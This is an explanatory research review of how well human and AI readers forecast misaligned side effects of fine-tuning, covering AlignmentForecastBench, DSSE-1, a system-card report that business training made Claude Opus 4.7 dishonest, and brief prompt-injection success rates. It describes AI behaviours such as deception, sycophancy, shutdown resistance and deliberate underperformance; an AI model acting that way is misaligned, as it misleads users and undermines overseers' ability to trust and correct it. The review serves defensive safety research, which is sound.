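The simplest way to find out what a model might learn from a dataset is to read the dataset, or have another model read it. This requires no access to activations, so it also works for proprietary models. Measuring representations is worth the extra effort only if it predicts something a good reader would miss. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how well readers can predict the effects of fine-tuning.

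Readers see the users' requests, which gives them an advantage over methods that examine only the answers. A reader could therefore easily rate Betley and colleagues' educational dataset, in which users ask for vulnerable code, as less risky than their insecure dataset. Neither of the two studies tested readers on this pair.

### A benchmark for forecasts

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced AlignmentForecastBench, a set of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given kind of failure, such as deception, sycophancy or resistance to shutdown. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

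Ten of the datasets each show one type of failure in one subject. In the medical dataset, for example, the assistant invents statistics and sources. In the coding dataset, it plays down its abilities and gives deliberately shallow solutions. Six datasets contain correct answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining 16 come from two real post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat. The team left some of these clean and mixed bad examples into the others at rates of 10% to 50%.

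For each kind of failure, the team used 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, one of them misaligned. In one question about sycophancy, a user plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option is to applaud the idea. Each model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after.

An increase in misaligned answers counts as a failure only if it passes two tests:

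- *Consistency.* The increase across the 200 questions is larger than chance would explain (p < 0.05 in a paired Wilcoxon test).
- *Size.* The average increase exceeds μ + Kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the same model showed after training on the six harmless datasets. The team chose K for each model so that harmless training would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

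The size test is necessary because, with so many answers, an increase of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and K is 2. Training on a new dataset must then raise the rate by more than 1 point to pass the test.

The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets that the team had kept out of the training questions. The answer to 95 of its 426 questions (22%) was yes.

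### AUROC

The main measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the same measure as the AUC that Yu and colleagues used for moral posts. To draw the curve, a researcher flags every question with a forecast above a threshold, then lowers the threshold step by step. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, with the share of failures flagged on the vertical axis and the share of non-failures flagged on the horizontal axis.

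The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-failure, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two failures have forecasts of 60% and 30%, and three non-failures have forecasts of 40%, 20% and 10%. The failure has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every forecast in the example would leave it at 0.83. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and answering 22% to every question in the test would score about 0.17.

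They also report accuracy on a version of the test in which half the answers are yes. On the original test, a forecaster could get 78% of the questions right by always answering no.

### Why models do poorly when asked directly

The team showed 17 frontier models the definition of a failure, the rule for counting it, a description of the model to be trained and 100 examples from the dataset, then asked each for the probability of that failure. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.653, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Models that forecast the effects of their own training did slightly worse than chance, at 0.448.

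Reading too little of the data does not seem to be the problem. In a smaller test with two of the models, forecasts based on 200 or 350 examples were no better than those based on 100.

A more likely reason is that the models do not know which failures are common after fine-tuning. A baseline that ignored the dataset and forecast each failure's average frequency in the training questions had an AUROC of 0.713, better than any of the 17 models. Three frontier models improved from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when the team added a table showing how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset.

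The models also had to guess how large an increase must be to pass the size test. The prompt explained the test but did not give the threshold, because calculating it requires six fine-tuning runs on the model in question. The team did not test how much the missing threshold affected the forecasts.

### A forecast from four signals

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into parts. Their forecaster uses four numbers:

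- α, the *base rate*, is how often this kind of failure occurred in the training questions.
- γ, the *coherence score*, rates how consistently and deliberately the data pushes a model towards this particular failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and a second model turns the report into a score.
- B, the *breadth score*, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failures. The team uses it to represent how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour.
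- b, the *prior tendency*, is how often the model chose the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

The breadth score correlated at 0.79 with the number of different failures that a dataset caused. This correlation is the justification for measuring breadth with a maximum, which may otherwise seem odd.

A logistic regression combines the four numbers, each expressed in standard deviations from its average:

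p = σ(−1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b)

If every predictor is average, the forecast is σ(−1.97), or 12%. If the breadth and coherence scores are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%. If only the model's prior tendency is one standard deviation above average, the forecast falls slightly, to 10%.

This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134, and it was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. An open model that the team fine-tuned for forecasting reached an AUROC of 0.682. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers as the regression, it did nearly as well at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%.

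The forecaster needs results from earlier training, but it can make predictions without anyone training the model in question. The team fitted the regression to 2,336 outcomes from 154 combinations of model and dataset. About 1,000 would have been enough, because accuracy hardly improved beyond that.

The AUROC is also less certain than it would be with 426 independent questions, because the questions come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat. Across 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the AUROC mostly fell between 0.71 and 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

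### Breadth matters more than the particular failure

The team tested what each number contributes by refitting the regression without some of them. The right-hand column below compares only questions about the same kind of failure, which is closer to the problem of choosing between datasets. The AUROC with all four numbers is slightly lower than 0.801 because the team fit these versions on less data.

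| Information used | All questions | Same kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| All four numbers | 0.797 | 0.792 |
| All except the coherence score | 0.802 | 0.800 |

In forecasting which dataset to worry about, the breadth score, which measures how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour, has by far the largest weight. The coherence score for the particular failure adds nothing to it. The two scores are so closely correlated (0.97) that either can replace the other. This overlap also makes the weight on coherence negative, which does not mean that pushing towards a failure makes it less likely.

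The base rate is useful for predicting *which* failures will follow from a given dataset. For questions about the same dataset, the base rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.824. Adding the prior tendency raised this to 0.841, and reading the data did not improve it further.

The forecaster therefore combines a general danger rating for the dataset with a list of failures that tend to occur. It has not learned which kinds of data lead to which failures. Similarly, Ong and colleagues found that the largest side effects of steering depended mostly on which behaviours change easily. A map of associations would have to predict side effects better than a forecast based only on how dangerous the dataset is and which failures are common.

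The model's prior tendency adds little once the forecaster has read the data. Leaving it out lowered the AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.782. It matters more in the right-hand column of the table, where it must account for the whole rise from 0.500 to 0.700. Models that started with fewer misaligned answers failed more often, and Chen and colleagues think this is largely because they define a failure as an increase. With only five models in the test, the pattern could also reflect other differences between them.

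The forecaster knows almost nothing else about the model, so measurements of activations could add useful information. In the training questions, the kind of failure accounted for 8% of the variation in outcomes, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, and from noise. A danger rating that is the same for every model can't predict the effects of those combinations, but activations might, because they show how a given model represents a given dataset.

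### Multiple-choice answers and open conversation

The benchmark measures only whether a model picks a sycophantic option from a list, which is not the same as being sycophantic in conversation. The team's attempt to use the forecasts to clean data suggests that the difference matters.

They took 1,000 UltraChat conversations and had a classifier remove those that showed any failure the forecaster had flagged, which left 756. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models trained on the filtered data were less misaligned than models trained on the full data, but mostly by very little. In Qwen3.5-4B, the increase in misaligned answers fell from 2.05 to 0.92 percentage points. In GPT-4.1, it fell only from 1.28 to 1.17 points, and removing 244 conversations at random lowered it further, to 0.73 points.

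In the open-conversation test, another model talked to versions of GPT-4.1 for up to 30 turns, and a judge rated how concerning their behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the full data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two averages is too small to show that filtering had an effect.

UltraChat contains little misbehaviour to remove, so this was a hard test of filtering. When the team replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions by 26% in one model and 59% in another. Some bad examples are also hard to recognise individually. In a separate test, a classifier found 2% of the examples in which the assistant deliberately underperformed, and 21% with the forecaster's signals.

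### Researchers against a frontier model

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI readers on harder material. Its collection, DSSE-1, contains 6,575 small datasets, each of which makes a model more likely to show one of eight target behaviours. The researchers looked for datasets that resemble ordinary training data but have effects readers would not expect. For example, one dataset contains friendly tips about cooking and schoolwork. A small model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home, then advised them not to drive for 24 hours.

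For the main comparison, the team recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 each read eight of 64 datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. They saw ten examples at first and could open all 150.

The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Chance is this high because every dataset in the study caused at least one behaviour besides its target, and the team accepted any of them as a correct answer. Counting only the target behaviour gives a lower score for everyone:

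| | Any behaviour the dataset caused | Target behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The model was clearly better than the researchers by either standard, but the 86% figure overstates how well it predicted side effects from the data. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the target, it usually predicted that the dataset would make a model resist being shut down. This was a good guess because 43 of the 64 datasets had that effect. Someone who always gave this answer without reading the data would have been right at least 67% of the time, more often than the researchers. The 57% figure is therefore better evidence that the model learned something from the data.

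The frontier models that Chen and colleagues tested did much worse, but they had to judge whether a failure would occur at all, and often none did. The readers in DSSE-1 knew that every dataset had an effect and only had to identify it. A developer with a new dataset has to do both, without a list of possible effects.

Ye and colleagues then trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the datasets they had found using Qwen3-1.7B. The target behaviour increased in all five models for 72% of the datasets. Many of these effects therefore depend more on the data than on the model, which is encouraging for attempts to predict side effects by reading the data alone.

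However, surprising effects were less likely to carry over to other models. Three AI readers also had to pick each dataset's target behaviour from a list. When all three were right, the effect appeared in all five models 84% of the time, compared with 53% when all three were wrong. The effects that readers miss may therefore depend more on the particular model, and activations should be most useful for predicting effects of that kind. Alternatively, these effects may be weaker and so harder to detect in any model. Some datasets did not reproduce their effect even when the team trained the original model on them again.

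### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Unexpected side effects also occur in commercial models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, Opus 4.7, received training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

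The removal hurt performance on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviour in the simulation, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suggests that the removal probably also made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The evidence is mixed. With extended thinking on and extra safeguards off, single attacks in a coding test succeeded 7.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, compared with 2.3% on Opus 4.7. In a web browsing test, the success rate was lower on Opus 4.8 (31.5%) than on Opus 4.7 (40.0%), but the attackers had developed those attacks against Opus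 4.7.

The link between business training and dishonesty is easy to explain in hindsight, because bluffing can help in a negotiation. Anyone reading the training tasks might have suspected it, but Anthropic would still not have known whether the effect would be large enough to justify giving up the business skills.

Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a business-skill dataset, while Anthropic discusses it as a matter of training environments, in which a model acts and receives rewards. The difference matters for forecasting because the readers in both studies judged fixed example answers, whereas a model in an environment produces its own answers during training. A reader would then have to predict which strategies the rewards will encourage.

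### Readers and activation methods on the same data

No one seems to have fairly compared a capable reader with an activation method on the same datasets. Wang and colleagues came closest. They added a dataset's average activation to an untrained model, and they also tried a keyword search and asked GPT-4o to judge the data's content. Both text methods gave a score of 0% for pandas, New York, Reagan and the UK. But the team had already removed anything that seemed connected to these subjects, which made the test unfair to readers.

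Even on this data, the activation method had only a small advantage. A reader who found nothing suspicious would presumably predict no change in the model's preferences. For Qwen3-14B, that prediction would have been off by an average of 46 percentage points across the four datasets, compared with 41 points for the activation forecasts.

Liu et al. and Sun et al. compared activations with text embeddings, but embeddings only measure how similar texts are. A language model that reads the data can also reason about why someone would write a given answer and what the user had asked for.

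Chen and colleagues did not run Wang and colleagues' method on their own benchmark because, they say, it can't be applied to proprietary models. However, four of the five models in their final test have publicly available weights. They cite the model's prior tendency as the nearest substitute, and it had an AUROC of 0.410 by itself. That figure doesn't indicate how well activation methods would do, because the prior tendency is the same whatever the dataset contains.

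A direct test would add an activation measure, such as the cosine between a dataset's direction and a value direction, to the regression with four signals. If the AUROC for new models and datasets rose clearly above 0.80, the activations would be adding information that the reader had missed. DSSE-1 allows a more demanding test, because all three AI readers failed to identify the target behaviour for 20% of its datasets. Obtaining the activations would take little compute, since the team found the datasets using a small open model. Ye and colleagues suggest using the collection to test prediction methods, including those based on activations, but did not test any activation methods themselves.
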